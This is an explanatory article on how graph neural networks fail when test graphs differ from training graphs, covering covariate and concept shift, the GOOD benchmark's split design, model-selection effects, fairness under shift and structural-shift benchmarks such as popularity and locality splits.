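# Out-of-distribution generalisation for graph neural networks: benchmarks, invariant learning and fairness

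## What goes wrong when a graph neural network meets graphs unlike its training data?

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a citation network, they are papers and citations, and in a social network, they are people and friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. It uses these representations to predict, for example, a paper's subject or whether a molecule inhibits HIV.

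Ordinary training assumes that the graphs a network is later used on come from the same probability distribution as its training graphs. Data from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD generalisation is the problem of staying accurate on OOD data. Researchers first studied it mostly on images, and work on graphs accelerated around 2022.

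### How a graph neural network computes

Two matrices describe a graph to the network. The feature matrix $F$ has one row per node, holding for instance the chemical element of an atom. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. For three nodes in a line, a–b–c, with one number as the feature of each:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

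The computation proceeds in rounds of message passing. In each round every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, combines them and updates its own. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, use a simple version in which the combination is a sum:

$$h_v^{(t)}=\sigma\Big(W_2\,h_v^{(t-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}W_1\,h_u^{(t-1)}+b\Big)$$

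Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $t$, starting from its row of $F$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. Training sets the weights $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$, which in general differ from round to round, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function, such as the one that replaces negative numbers by zero. With both weights equal to 1 and $b=0$ throughout, the line of three nodes gives:

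| Node | Feature | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| b | 2 | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 |
| c | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 |

The 9 at node a already contains the feature of c, although no edge joins the two, because after $k$ rounds a node has information from up to $k$ steps away. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, traces both the strengths and the typical failures of GNNs to two design choices, ignoring the order of the neighbours and using the same weights at every node. One trained network can therefore run on a graph of any size, but its answers may not be right there. If b gains a third neighbour with feature 2, its value after one round rises from 6 to 8, though nothing about b itself has changed. If the network averaged the neighbours instead of adding them up, the new one would make no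 difference, because 1 and 3 already average to 2. Architectures differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums them, the graph convolutional network (GCN) takes a kind of average weighted by the number of neighbours, and the graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights. The architecture on which a training method runs is called its backbone.

Some tasks require a prediction for each node, others a single prediction for the whole graph. For a whole graph, a final readout step pools the node vectors, for example by adding them (3 + 6 + 5 = 14 after one round above). Node prediction often takes place inside a single connected graph, so every node and edge is available during training and only the labels of the test nodes are missing. In graph prediction, the test graphs are new. In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025)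 generated families of 1,000 artificial graphs and compared testing on the training graph with testing on unseen graphs. The task in both cases was to identify which community a node belongs to. GIN ranked near the top when training and test nodes shared one graph, but did badly on unseen graphs. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the structure of the one graph.

### Ordinary training and two kinds of shift

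Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $N$ training examples with inputs $X_i$ and labels $Y_i$, it looks for the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\min_f\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(f(X_i),Y_i\big)$$

where $X$ stands for the whole input, features and adjacency matrix together, and $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label. What a user wants is a small expected loss on the test distribution, and this is how the survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, defines the problem. If the two distributions are the same, a low training loss on enough data brings a low test loss with it. Once they differ, that guarantee is gone.

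They can differ in two ways, because the joint distribution of inputs and labels has two factors:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)$$

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes while the relation between input and label, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. That relation changes under concept shift.

A toy problem illustrates both kinds of shift. Each graph consists of a small motif (a house, a cycle or a crane) attached to a larger base (a wheel, a tree or a ladder), and the motif alone determines the label. To create concept shift, the *GOOD* benchmark (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) pairs houses with wheels, cycles with trees and cranes with ladders in the training data, at rates of 99%, 97% and 95%. A network that predicts the label from the base alone is right on about 97% of the training graphs. The test set removes the pairing, and the same network is then right on only a third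 of the graphs, no better than guessing. To create covariate shift, the benchmark uses wheels, trees and ladders as bases in training and a simple path, which never occurred in training, as the base in testing.

The base is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. Gui and colleagues use the term "concept shift" for the first case in the sense that the relation between the base and the label changes, even though $P(Y\mid X)$ for the complete graph cannot change if the motif determines the label.

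Experiments suggest that trained networks do rely on the base. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced this form of the problem in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* and varied the strength of the pairing. In their training sets, each motif has its preferred base with probability $b$ and each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$; in the test set, motifs and bases combine at random. ERM reached 43.0% accuracy after training on balanced data, 39.7% with $b=0.5$, 38.9% with $b=0.7$ and 33.6% with $b=0.9$, which is chance level for three classes. Accuracy is poor even after balanced training, probably because the test set also contains larger bases, which adds a second shift. Node features can mislead in the same way. In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built training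 sets in which most graphs with a house also had green nodes, and ERM's accuracy dropped as such biases grew.

### The causal picture

Most of the methods that try to repair this start from a story about how the data arise. It has five characters. The causal part $C$ (the motif) determines the label $Y$. The spurious part $S$ (the base) does not. $C$ and $S$ together produce the observed graph $G$, and the network sees only $G$, with no marking of which piece is which. The environment $E$ is whatever distinguishes one source of data from another, such as the university, the year or the laboratory, and it influences $S$ but leaves the relation between $C$ and $Y$ alone. In practice an environment is a group of training examples that share one distribution. The aim is then a predictor whose loss is small in the worst environment, including those that the training data lack:

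$$\min_f\ \max_{e}\ R^e(f)$$

with $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$. No method can achieve this without assumptions about how environments may differ, and the assumption here is that the link from $C$ to $Y$ holds in all of them.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways in which $S$ can become tied to the label. In one, $S$ depends on $C$ and the environment, as when most house motifs in a dataset are attached to wheel bases. The base then gives no information about the label beyond what the motif already gives. With unlimited data, a network would in principle learn to rely on the motif, which is right every time, over the base, which is right 97% of the time. But the base is easy to learn, and only three graphs in a hundred give the network evidence against relying on it.

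In the other, $S$ depends on the label itself, and here ERM goes wrong however much data it has. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, work this out for a citation network. The task is to predict a paper's sub-area, which they treat as a number, from two features. The venue where it appeared is a cause of the label; its citation index is a consequence of the label, blurred by noise whose spread $\sigma_e$ reflects differences between environments. A predictor that puts weight 1 on the venue and 0 on the citation index would be equally good everywhere. ERM arrives instead at the weights

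$$\theta_{\text{venue}}=\frac{1+\sigma_e^2}{2+\sigma_e^2},\qquad \theta_{\text{citations}}=\frac{1}{2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With $\sigma_e=1$ these are two thirds and one third. The weight on citations never reaches zero, because the citation index carries information about the part of the label that the venue doesn't explain, and using it lowers the average loss. The model relies on citations more when the training environments differ less.

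### What graphs add

Much of this also applies to images, but graphs can shift in additional ways. The number of nodes, their degrees (how many neighbours each has) and the pattern of connections can all change, alone or together with the features.

A GNN can fail on graphs larger than those it was trained on, even when it is capable of computing the right answer. For example, a GNN can count a graph's edges by using one round of message passing to find each node's degree, then adding up the degrees and halving the total. But if every training graph is a ring, which has as many edges as nodes, a network that counts nodes instead will fit the training data perfectly and be wrong on almost all other graphs. Yehudai and colleagues prove a more general result. If every test graph contains a node whose surroundings, as far as the GNN can distinguish them, never occurred in training, then some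 GNN solves the task perfectly on the training graphs and is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on the test graphs. Larger graphs easily meet this condition. When each pair of $n$ nodes is linked with a fixed probability $p$, the average degree is about $np$, so doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the average number of neighbours. The proof shows only that bad solutions exist, but in the same researchers' experiments on synthetic graphs, training tended to produce them.

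A change in graph size does less harm when the neighbourhoods stay similar. Van Langendonck and colleagues trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 700, using a generator that sets average degree separately from size. Performance on assigning nodes to communities, which needs only local information, fell by about 2%. When the task was to count the triangles in the whole graph, GIN solved it on small graphs but failed on large ones, while a graph transformer, which adds attention between all pairs of nodes, continued to perform well.

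Homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, can shift as well. For a single node it is the share of neighbours that have the node's own label:

$$h_v=\frac{|\{u\in N(v): y_u=y_v\}|}{|N(v)|}$$

Message passing makes a node's representation more like those of its neighbours, which helps if they belong to the same class and can hurt if they do not. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, measured this effect with six GNNs on five datasets. In the two datasets where most neighbours share a label, every GNN did worse on the nodes with the fewest same-label neighbours, and a plain network that ignores the edges beat all six on those nodes. Results on the other three datasets were mixed. The GNNs sometimes still held the information they needed. Of 17 cases where retraining helped significantly, eight got more than 70% of the gain from retraining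 the entire network by retraining only the final layer, and 13 did so by retraining the whole classification head.

The effect of higher homophily in the test graphs depends on the training graphs. In experiments by Van Langendonck and colleagues, a rise of 0.1 could improve the performance of a model trained at medium homophily and harm that of one trained at low homophily.

The last complication is that nodes in a graph, unlike photographs in a training set, are not separate draws. Two linked papers in a citation network appear in each other's input. Wu, Yan and colleagues therefore cut the graph into ego-graphs, one per node, each containing the node and everything within a fixed number of steps. This gives a list of inputs and labels to which the definitions above apply, although the ego-graphs overlap. It does not add environments, because a network of 100,000 papers is usually one graph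 from one source, and a method that has to compare environments then has only one.

### Molecules and people

In chemistry, the usual test for such failures groups molecules by scaffold, the core framework that remains once the side groups are removed. Under a random split, molecules with the same scaffold land in both the training and the test set, as *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) explains, so the test score overstates how well the model handles new scaffolds. A scaffold split puts each group entirely in one set or the other. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) compares the two kinds of split, at equal sizes, on six molecular datasets. It scores a GCN by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive molecule above a random negative one. The score was lower under the scaffold split on five of the six datasets, and by 0.28 on BBBP, which records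 whether compounds cross from the blood into the brain. These are single runs without tuning, so the exact differences are not reliable. A change in the number of atoms can reduce performance even more than a change in scaffold. On HIV inhibition, Gui and colleagues report that the score of a model trained by standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM) fell from 82.8 to 69.6 (out of 100) when the scaffolds were new, and from 83.7 to 59.9 when the molecules differed in size.

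In the causal picture, $C$ would be a functional group, the small set of atoms responsible for the property, and $S$ would be the scaffold. This picture fits molecules less well than it fits the toy problem, because molecules that share a scaffold often share biological properties too. A scaffold is therefore not as clearly irrelevant as a wheel or a ladder.

Accuracy can fall just as steeply on data about people. One of the GOOD datasets is a friendship network of users of the streaming site Twitch, and the task is to predict who streams mature content. ERM's score fell from 70.7 to 49.0 when the test users spoke different languages from the training users.

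A distribution shift can make a GNN unfair as well as less accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* that most earlier work on shifts in graphs tried to keep accuracy stable and paid little attention to fairness. They describe a hypothetical GNN that recommends jobs, trained to be fair on the social network of one state and then used in another, where people link more often to others of their own race. Suppose some feature averages 0 in one racial group and 1 in the other. If everyone's neighbours are split evenly between the groups, averaging over neighbours gives about 0.5 for both groups, and the result contains almost no information about race. If nine in ten neighbours are from a person's own group, the averages are 0.1 and 0.9. The network can then tell the groups apart and may steer one of them towards worse-paid jobs,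 even though its weights have not changed since training.

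## How does a benchmark turn a graph dataset into a test of generalisation?

The Twitch and HIV inhibition scores quoted above, like many results in later papers, come from GOOD, a benchmark by Gui and colleagues. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) calls it "the most comprehensive and authoritative benchmark" of its kind. The meaning of a GOOD score depends on how Gui and colleagues divided the data.

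GOOD has 11 datasets, six for predictions about whole graphs and five for predictions about nodes. Eight contain real data. For GOOD-CMNIST, Gui and colleagues turned real images of handwritten digits into graphs and added artificial colours. They generated the other two from scratch: GOOD-Motif, the toy problem with houses and wheels, and GOOD-CBAS, a graph with 80 house-shaped motifs attached.

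GOOD pairs each dataset with one or two features that should have no bearing on the label, such as the scaffold of a molecule or the length of a sentence, for a total of 17 combinations. Examples that share a value of the feature form a domain. Each combination comes in three versions, one with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with a random split as a control, which makes 51 splits. Earlier graph benchmarks did not offer both kinds of shift on the same feature of the same data, so researchers could not use them to tell which kind does more harm.

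Gui and colleagues wanted their benchmark, GOOD, to have clear gaps between training and test performance, and shifts that a model could in principle overcome. Because they were looking for gaps, the ones in GOOD are poor evidence of how often networks fail in practice.

### Covariate splits: sort and cut

In a covariate split, the test set contains values of the feature that never occur in training. To split a real dataset such as GOOD-HIV, Gui and colleagues sort the 41,127 molecules by scaffold and cut the sorted list so that no scaffold lies on both sides of a cut. About 80% of the molecules are used for training, and about 4,100 each for validation and testing. There are too many scaffolds for each to be its own environment, so similar ones share an environment. For a node dataset, they sort and cut the list of nodes in the same way but keep the graph whole.

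Artificial data doesn't need to be sorted, because each split can be created with different features. In GOOD-CMNIST, the training digits have five colours, the validation digits have a sixth and the test digits have a seventh. In GOOD-Motif, the validation graphs have stars as their bases and the test graphs have paths.

Formally, the data are a mixture of domains $d_i$, each with a share $w_i$:

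$$P(Y,X)=\sum_i w_i\,P_{d_i}(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

Training and test sets differ only in the shares. Paths, for example, have a share of 0 in the motif training set and 1 in the test set. The last factor has no index $i$ because the relation between input and label is assumed to be the same in every domain.

### Concept splits: select until domain and label agree

A concept split uses the same domains throughout but changes how often each domain occurs with each label. Real molecules and papers come with fixed labels, so Gui and colleagues create the correlation by selecting graphs. They assign a probability to every combination of domain and label, then admit each graph to the first group with the probability for its combination. They repeat this on the remaining graphs with different probabilities, and the graphs left at the end form the last group. Each group is a "concept", a set of examples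 with its own correlation between domain and label, and the training concepts serve as the environments. If the labels are numbers, or there are very many of them, as with the 70 classes of the citation network GOOD-Cora, the procedure first reduces them to "high" and "low".

The motif problem shows what selection does. Suppose that its graphs were real data, 900 in all, with 100 for each combination of the three motifs and three bases. Call house–wheel, cycle–tree and crane–ladder the matching pairs. Admit matching graphs to the training set with probability 0.9 and all others with probability 0.05, and keep the rest for testing. On average this gives:

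| | Matching pairs | Other pairs | Share of matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graphs | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| Training set | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| Test set | 30 | 570 | 5% |

A network that has learned to predict "house" from a wheel is right on 90% of the training graphs but only 5% of the test graphs, far worse than guessing. The benchmark reverses the correlation by selecting graphs from a fixed set. Gui and colleagues aim for the same kind of reversal in their real datasets, where a domain that mostly occurs with one label in training mostly occurs with the other in testing.

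The GOOD-Motif data have no reversal, because Gui and colleagues could generate as many graphs of each type as they liked. The three training concepts have the pairing rates given earlier, 99%, 97% and 95%, and the pairing is weak in the validation set. Each training concept has 6,000 graphs, so about 60, 180 and 300 graphs break the pattern. The training rates are deliberately close together. If wheels went with houses in one environment and with cycles in another, the correlations would partly cancel out in the pooled training data, and relying on the base would do less to reduce ERM's training loss. But this similarity also makes the environments of little use to a method that looks for differences between them.

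### Why a pure concept shift is impossible

By the textbook definition, a concept shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$ and leaves $P(X)$ unchanged. Selecting from real data cannot produce such a shift if part of the input, $X_{\text{inv}}$ (the motif), determines the label. Selecting graphs so that the irrelevant feature, $X_{\text{ind}}$ (the base), correlates with the label also makes the base correlate with the motif, because the label follows from the motif. This changes the joint distribution of motif and base, which is $P(X)$.

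In GOOD-Motif the change is easy to calculate. If all motifs are equally common, the average rate is 97% and exceptions spread evenly, the shares of the nine combinations in the training set are:

| | Wheel | Tree | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 32.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Cycle | 0.5% | 32.3% | 0.5% |
| Crane | 0.5% | 0.5% | 32.3% |

In the test set, each of the nine combinations of motif and base makes up 11.1% of the graphs. Each motif and each base still makes up a third, but a house on a tree is now 22 times as common as in the training set. A pure concept shift would require new labels for the same graphs, and then the motif would no longer determine the label. Gui and colleagues accept that their concept shifts always bring some covariate shift.

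GOOD-Motif also helps to interpret the experiment by Wu, Wang and colleagues in which ERM fell to chance level when a pairing of motif and base was combined with larger test bases. Gui and colleagues tested the pairing and the size change separately. Under the pairing alone, which is stronger than any that Wu and colleagues used, ERM's accuracy was 92.0% on ID data and 81.4% on OOD data. When only the size of the base changed, it was 92.3% on ID data and 51.7% on OOD data. The two studies used different networks and graphs, but the comparison suggests that base size caused much of the drop in accuracy in the earlier one.

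### Five subsets and two ways to choose a model

After the cut or selection, Gui and colleagues shuffle the training part and set some of it aside for ID validation and ID testing. Each shifted split then has five subsets. For GOOD-HIV with scaffold as the feature, the numbers of molecules are:

| | Training | ID validation | ID test | OOD validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 24,682 | 4,112 | 4,112 | 4,113 | 4,108 |
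| Concept | 15,209 | 3,258 | 3,258 | 9,365 | 10,037 |

The concept split leaves much less data for training, so results for the two kinds of shift are not fully comparable. In GOOD's code, the plain names "val" and "test" refer to the OOD subsets.

Researchers use a validation set to choose between versions of a model, keeping the one with the best score. These versions include checkpoints, which are states of the network saved during training, and models trained with different settings, since most methods have settings to tune. The best version may differ between two validation sets, and Gui and colleagues report the best one for each.

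Whether ID or OOD validation data is used to pick the checkpoint can matter more than anything else in the experiment. On GOOD-HIV with size as the feature and concept shift, ERM has an OOD score of 44.8 with ID validation and 63.3 with OOD validation. (The score is the ROC-AUC times 100, so 50 is guessing.) ERM has no special settings to tune, so the choice of checkpoint alone accounts for the difference. A score of 44.8 means that the network ranks inhibitors below other molecules more often than not, which is what one would expect if the link between size and label is reversed in the test data. On ID test data, the checkpoint picked by ID validation scores higher, with 88.1 against 83.0. Earlier stopping probably doesn't explain the better OOD score, because in a single run for which Gui and colleagues list the training scores, the checkpoint picked by OOD validation fitted the training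 data better, with 99.97 against 98.5.

Selecting models on OOD rather than in-distribution validation data improves ERM's OOD score in 31 of the 34 shifted splits, though often by less than a point. The exceptions are the covariate splits of GOOD-Motif by base, GOOD-ZINC by scaffold and GOOD-CBAS by colour. All four gains of more than five points occur under concept shift, probably because the validation set there lies between the training and test sets. In the concept splits of GOOD-Motif and GOOD-CMNIST, the spurious correlation is strong in training, weak in validation and absent in testing, so a model that does well in validation already relies less on that correlation. The covariate split of GOOD-Motif by base has no such progression, since the star graphs used for validation are not an intermediate step between training bases such as the wheel and the paths used for testing.

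Research on images had already shown how much depends on this step. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared three ways of choosing a model: validation on held-out data from the training domains, validation on each training domain in turn while training on the others, and validation on data from the test domain. On Colored MNIST, a dataset of digits with misleading colours, ERM had accuracies of 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5% respectively. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which one classifier is best in every environment, had 51.8%, 36.3% and 70.2%. IRM therefore led ERM by almost 12 points only when validation used data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they regard a method as incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

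OOD validation in GOOD is a compromise between these procedures, because the validation domain is neither a training domain nor the test domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does the same in some of its experiments, with a validation environment whose spurious correlation lies between those of training and testing. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) is stricter and validates only on training domains to avoid leaking information about the test, but concedes that this may not be the best guide to OOD performance.

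Which of the two scores is relevant depends on the data a user has. For a chemist who has labelled some molecules of an unfamiliar kind, and expects to meet others that differ in a similar way, it is the score under OOD validation. For someone with only the original training data, it is the score under ID validation, which in the HIV example is worse than guessing. Papers that report only the higher score describe the chemist's situation. SRGNN, one of the methods in GOOD's comparison, also uses the OOD validation data during training, to make its representation of the training data more similar to that of the validation data.

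### How far ordinary training falls

The table gives ERM's scores on all 34 shifted splits, averaged over ten runs. The ID column reports the model selected by ID validation, and the OOD column reports the model selected by OOD validation. Higher scores are better except on GOOD-ZINC, where the score is an average error.

| Dataset and prediction | Metric | Feature | Covariate: ID | Covariate: OOD | Concept: ID | Concept: OOD |
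|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV (inhibits the virus) | ROC-AUC | scaffold | 82.8 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| | | size | 83.7 | 59.9 | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| PCBA (128 biological assays) | average precision | scaffold | 33.5 | 16.9 | 26.0 | 21.6 |
| | | size | 34.3 | 17.9 | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| ZINC (solubility) | mean absolute error | scaffold | 0.122 | 0.200 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| | | size | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.132 | 0.140 |
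| SST2 (sentiment of a sentence) | accuracy | length | 89.8 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 72.4 |
| CMNIST (digit) | accuracy | colour | 78.0 | 28.6 | 90.0 | 42.9 |
| Motif (type of motif) | accuracy | base | 92.6 | 68.7 | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| | | size | 92.3 | 51.7 | 91.7 | 70.8 |
| Cora (topic of a paper) | accuracy | word diversity | 70.4 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| | | degree | 72.3 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 60.5 |
| Arxiv (subject area of a paper) | accuracy | year | 72.7 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 67.3 |
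| | | degree | 77.5 | 58.9 | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| Twitch (streams mature content) | accuracy | language | 70.7 | 49.0 | 80.3 | 57.3 |
| WebKB (type of web page) | accuracy | university | 38.3 | 14.3 | 65.0 | 27.8 |
| CBAS (role of a node) | accuracy | colour | 89.3 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 82.4 |

Performance drops on every split. Where the metric is accuracy, the drop ranges from 49 points for coloured digits under covariate shift to about 1.5 for GOOD-Cora by word diversity under concept shift. The feature used to make the split matters at least as much as the dataset. On GOOD-Arxiv, the same architecture loses 1.6 points when the covariate split is by year of publication and 18.6 when it is by number of citation links. The drop is larger under covariate shift for 11 of the 17 features and larger under concept shift for the other six.

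Results on GOOD-WebKB deserve little weight. Its covariate split has 244 pages for training and only 61 for the ID test, so each test page accounts for 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. In the one run with published training scores, the network classified 95% of the training pages correctly but only 39% of the ID test pages, so it generalised poorly even without a distribution shift.

The drop between the two columns also combines the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test examples. GOOD-Arxiv, split by degree, allows a rough estimate of the difficulty. A network trained and tested on a random split classifies 73.0% of all papers correctly. About 60% of the papers belong to the ID part of the covariate split, where accuracy is 77.5%. If the network from the random split does equally well on those, it must be right on only about 66% of the remaining papers, although it has trained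 on papers like them. Some of the fall from 77.5% to 58.9% would then occur without any shift, because the remaining papers are harder to classify.

There is also a good deal of variation behind the averages. On GOOD-Motif by base under covariate shift, ERM scores 68.7% in the original paper but 63.8% in GOOD's *Leaderboard*, a later set of results with a wider search over settings. The leaderboard score has a standard deviation of 10.4 points over ten runs, so the average is uncertain by about seven points either way, and a three-point gain over ERM on this split is very weak evidence that a new method is better. Other scores hardly changed. On coloured digits under covariate shift, for instance, the score went from 28.6% to 27.8%. Gui and colleagues also updated the datasets for the leaderboard and warn that a newer version of the chemistry software RDKit can change the results, so scores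 from different papers may not refer to identical data.

### What the design takes for granted

The test depends on the chosen feature being irrelevant to the label. In the artificial datasets, this is true by construction. For the real ones, Gui and colleagues argue case by case that the feature *should not* matter. They say a paper's popularity should not determine its class, and a gamer's language should not determine whether he or she streams mature content. But a feature that should not determine the label may still help predict it. Some areas of computer science have grown faster than others, for example, so a paper's year is evidence of its likely subject. A network that uses this evidence is not making a mistake, and a split by year also changes how common each subject is. Gui and colleagues admit that relevant and irrelevant features may be hard to separate in practice, but expect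 the shifts to be large enough for the benchmark to work anyway.

GOOD also labels each training example with its environment, for methods that need this information. The environments differ in the same feature that will shift in the test. Gui and colleagues chose this design because they think that no model can be expected to handle an unknown shift, and that the training environments should show what kind of shift to expect. The scores of methods that use these labels are likely to be too optimistic for users whose data have no such labels, or have labels for the wrong feature.

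Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, object to separating covariate and concept shift, because the two usually occur together in practice. They add that the node datasets in GOOD mostly shift node features such as language or year. Only two of the seven node-level selections, both by degree, concern graph structure. Their own method, which works on any graph, sorts the nodes by a structural property, such as closeness to one chosen node. The nodes at one end of the list become the ID part, which they divide at random into training, validation and test nodes. The nodes at the other end become the OOD test set, and those in between form a second validation set, which they don't use in their experiments.

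This recipe requires no judgement about what is relevant to the label, so it cannot be used to identify which kind of shift caused a failure. Its results also depend heavily on the share of nodes placed in the ID part. On AmazonPhoto, a network with 7,484 nodes, ERM's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 64.7% when the ID part was the half of the nodes closest to the chosen node. The drop disappeared when the ID part contained 90% of the nodes.

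A benchmark can also fail to penalise the use of spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes this criticism of many popular OOD benchmarks, on which models with higher ID accuracy generally also have higher OOD accuracy. The criticism applies only partly to GOOD. On GOOD-HIV by size under concept shift, the checkpoint with the better ID score has a much worse OOD score, as expected if the network relies on a spurious feature. On GOOD-Arxiv by year under covariate shift, the two checkpoints differ by half a point or less on either test, which gives no evidence of a harmful shortcut. This matters for papers that take only covariate splits from GOOD, such as *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025).

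A shortcut that seems harmless on average across a test set may still lower accuracy on some of the examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling dissimilar OOD examples can hide these failures and produce the usual positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Each OOD score in the table above is a single average over pooled examples, so it may hide such failures too.

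## Do the benchmark shifts resemble those met in practice?

Gui and colleagues created the shifts in GOOD by picking a feature and dividing the data along it. People who use a trained model can't choose how their data will shift. When a social network grows, for example, its new members may have different interests and fewer friends than the old ones, and the behaviour to be predicted may change too. Other benchmarks come closer to this by dividing the data by time or by properties that vary in real applications.

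### Properties chosen by researchers

DrugOOD, released in 2022, contains measurements of how strongly molecules bind to proteins. It has splits by scaffold and size, as GOOD does, and also by target protein and by assay, the experiment that produced the measurement. The assay split is close to what chemists face in practice, because those who train a model on old experiments want predictions for the next one. Two assays can give different values for the same molecule, so in this split the relation between input and label may change along with the inputs. DrugOOD offers its data at several levels of label noise, so researchers can check whether a method keeps its advantage when the measurements are unreliable.

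In many chemical benchmarks, scaffold splits usually put all molecules without rings into one group, however different they are, because these molecules have no scaffold. *Empty scaffold allocation bias in molecular distribution shift evaluation* reports that they make up from 0.1% to 49.8% of the molecules in 16 standard datasets, depending on the dataset. On test subsets made up of these molecules, the median ROC-AUC over all classification models and tasks was 0.60, compared with 0.72 on ordinary test folds. The difficulty of a scaffold split therefore depends partly on which set this group is assigned to. The HIV dataset has 1,582 molecules without a scaffold, a number equal to more than a third of GOOD's scaffold test set.

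For node prediction, Bazhenov and colleagues chose three structural properties with real labelling habits in mind. Search engines and social networks tend to label their most important pages or users first, so one split trains on popular nodes and tests on obscure ones. The measure of popularity is PageRank, the share of time that a random walk along the edges spends at each node. The shares $\pi$ satisfy

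$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi+\alpha\,p$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, $\alpha$ is the probability that the walk restarts at each step, and $p$ gives the probability of restarting at each node. For the popularity split, all nodes are equally likely restart points. If the walk always restarts at the same node, $\pi$ measures closeness to that node instead. This produces the locality split, which imitates a crawler that explores a graph outwards from one place.

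The density split uses the clustering coefficient, the share of possible edges among a node's neighbours that actually exist:

$$c_v=\frac{2\gamma_v}{d_v(d_v-1)}$$

Here $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$ and $\gamma_v$ the number of edges among its neighbours. A node with four neighbours and three edges among them has a coefficient of 0.5. Nodes with high coefficients form the ID half of the data.

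The table gives results for ordinary training on eight datasets. The falls are relative to ID accuracy, not in percentage points. The last column is the ROC-AUC, times 100, for distinguishing OOD from ID nodes by the network's uncertainty about them.

| Split | Average fall in accuracy | Largest fall | Detection of OOD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 4.4% | 10.0% (AmazonComputer) | 81.4 |
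| Locality | 13.6% | 30.9% (AmazonPhoto) | 85.7 |
| Density | 5.5% | 17.1% (CoraML) | 52.1 |

The locality shift lowers accuracy the most, but the network at least tends to be less certain about distant nodes. Under the density shift, its uncertainty usually doesn't rise for unfamiliar nodes. On AmazonComputer, accuracy falls by 7.9% and the detection score is 44, which means that the network is, more often than not, more certain about an unfamiliar node than a familiar one. Bazhenov and colleagues connect this to a known limit of standard GNNs, which cannot count triangles and so have trouble detecting that there are fewer of them.

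Changes that improve OOD accuracy can also make detection worse. The researchers modified the network to process each node more independently of its neighbours. Under the popularity split, this improved OOD accuracy on five of seven datasets but worsened detection on all seven. They also found that two training methods, Mixup (which trains on blends of pairs of examples) and ensembles of several networks, had the best average ranks on OOD nodes under all three splits, ahead of the more elaborate methods designed for distribution shift.

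Some evidence suggests that the popularity split is realistic. Dividing a citation network by publication date produces a similar shift, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and therefore have higher PageRank. The losses differ in size, though, since the covariate split of GOOD-Arxiv by degree reduced accuracy far more than the one by year. Evidence for the density split is weaker. Training nodes have higher clustering coefficients than test nodes in some real datasets and lower ones in others, and the experiments cover only the first case.

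### Splits by time

Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts are synthetic and that natural ones are preferable where they exist. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) provides some natural shifts in a benchmark of 14 node-prediction tasks from industry, many based on data from the Russian technology company Yandex. The tasks include finding fraudulent websites in a graph of 2.9 million sites, predicting traffic speed on road segments and predicting the prices of H&M products bought by the same customers.

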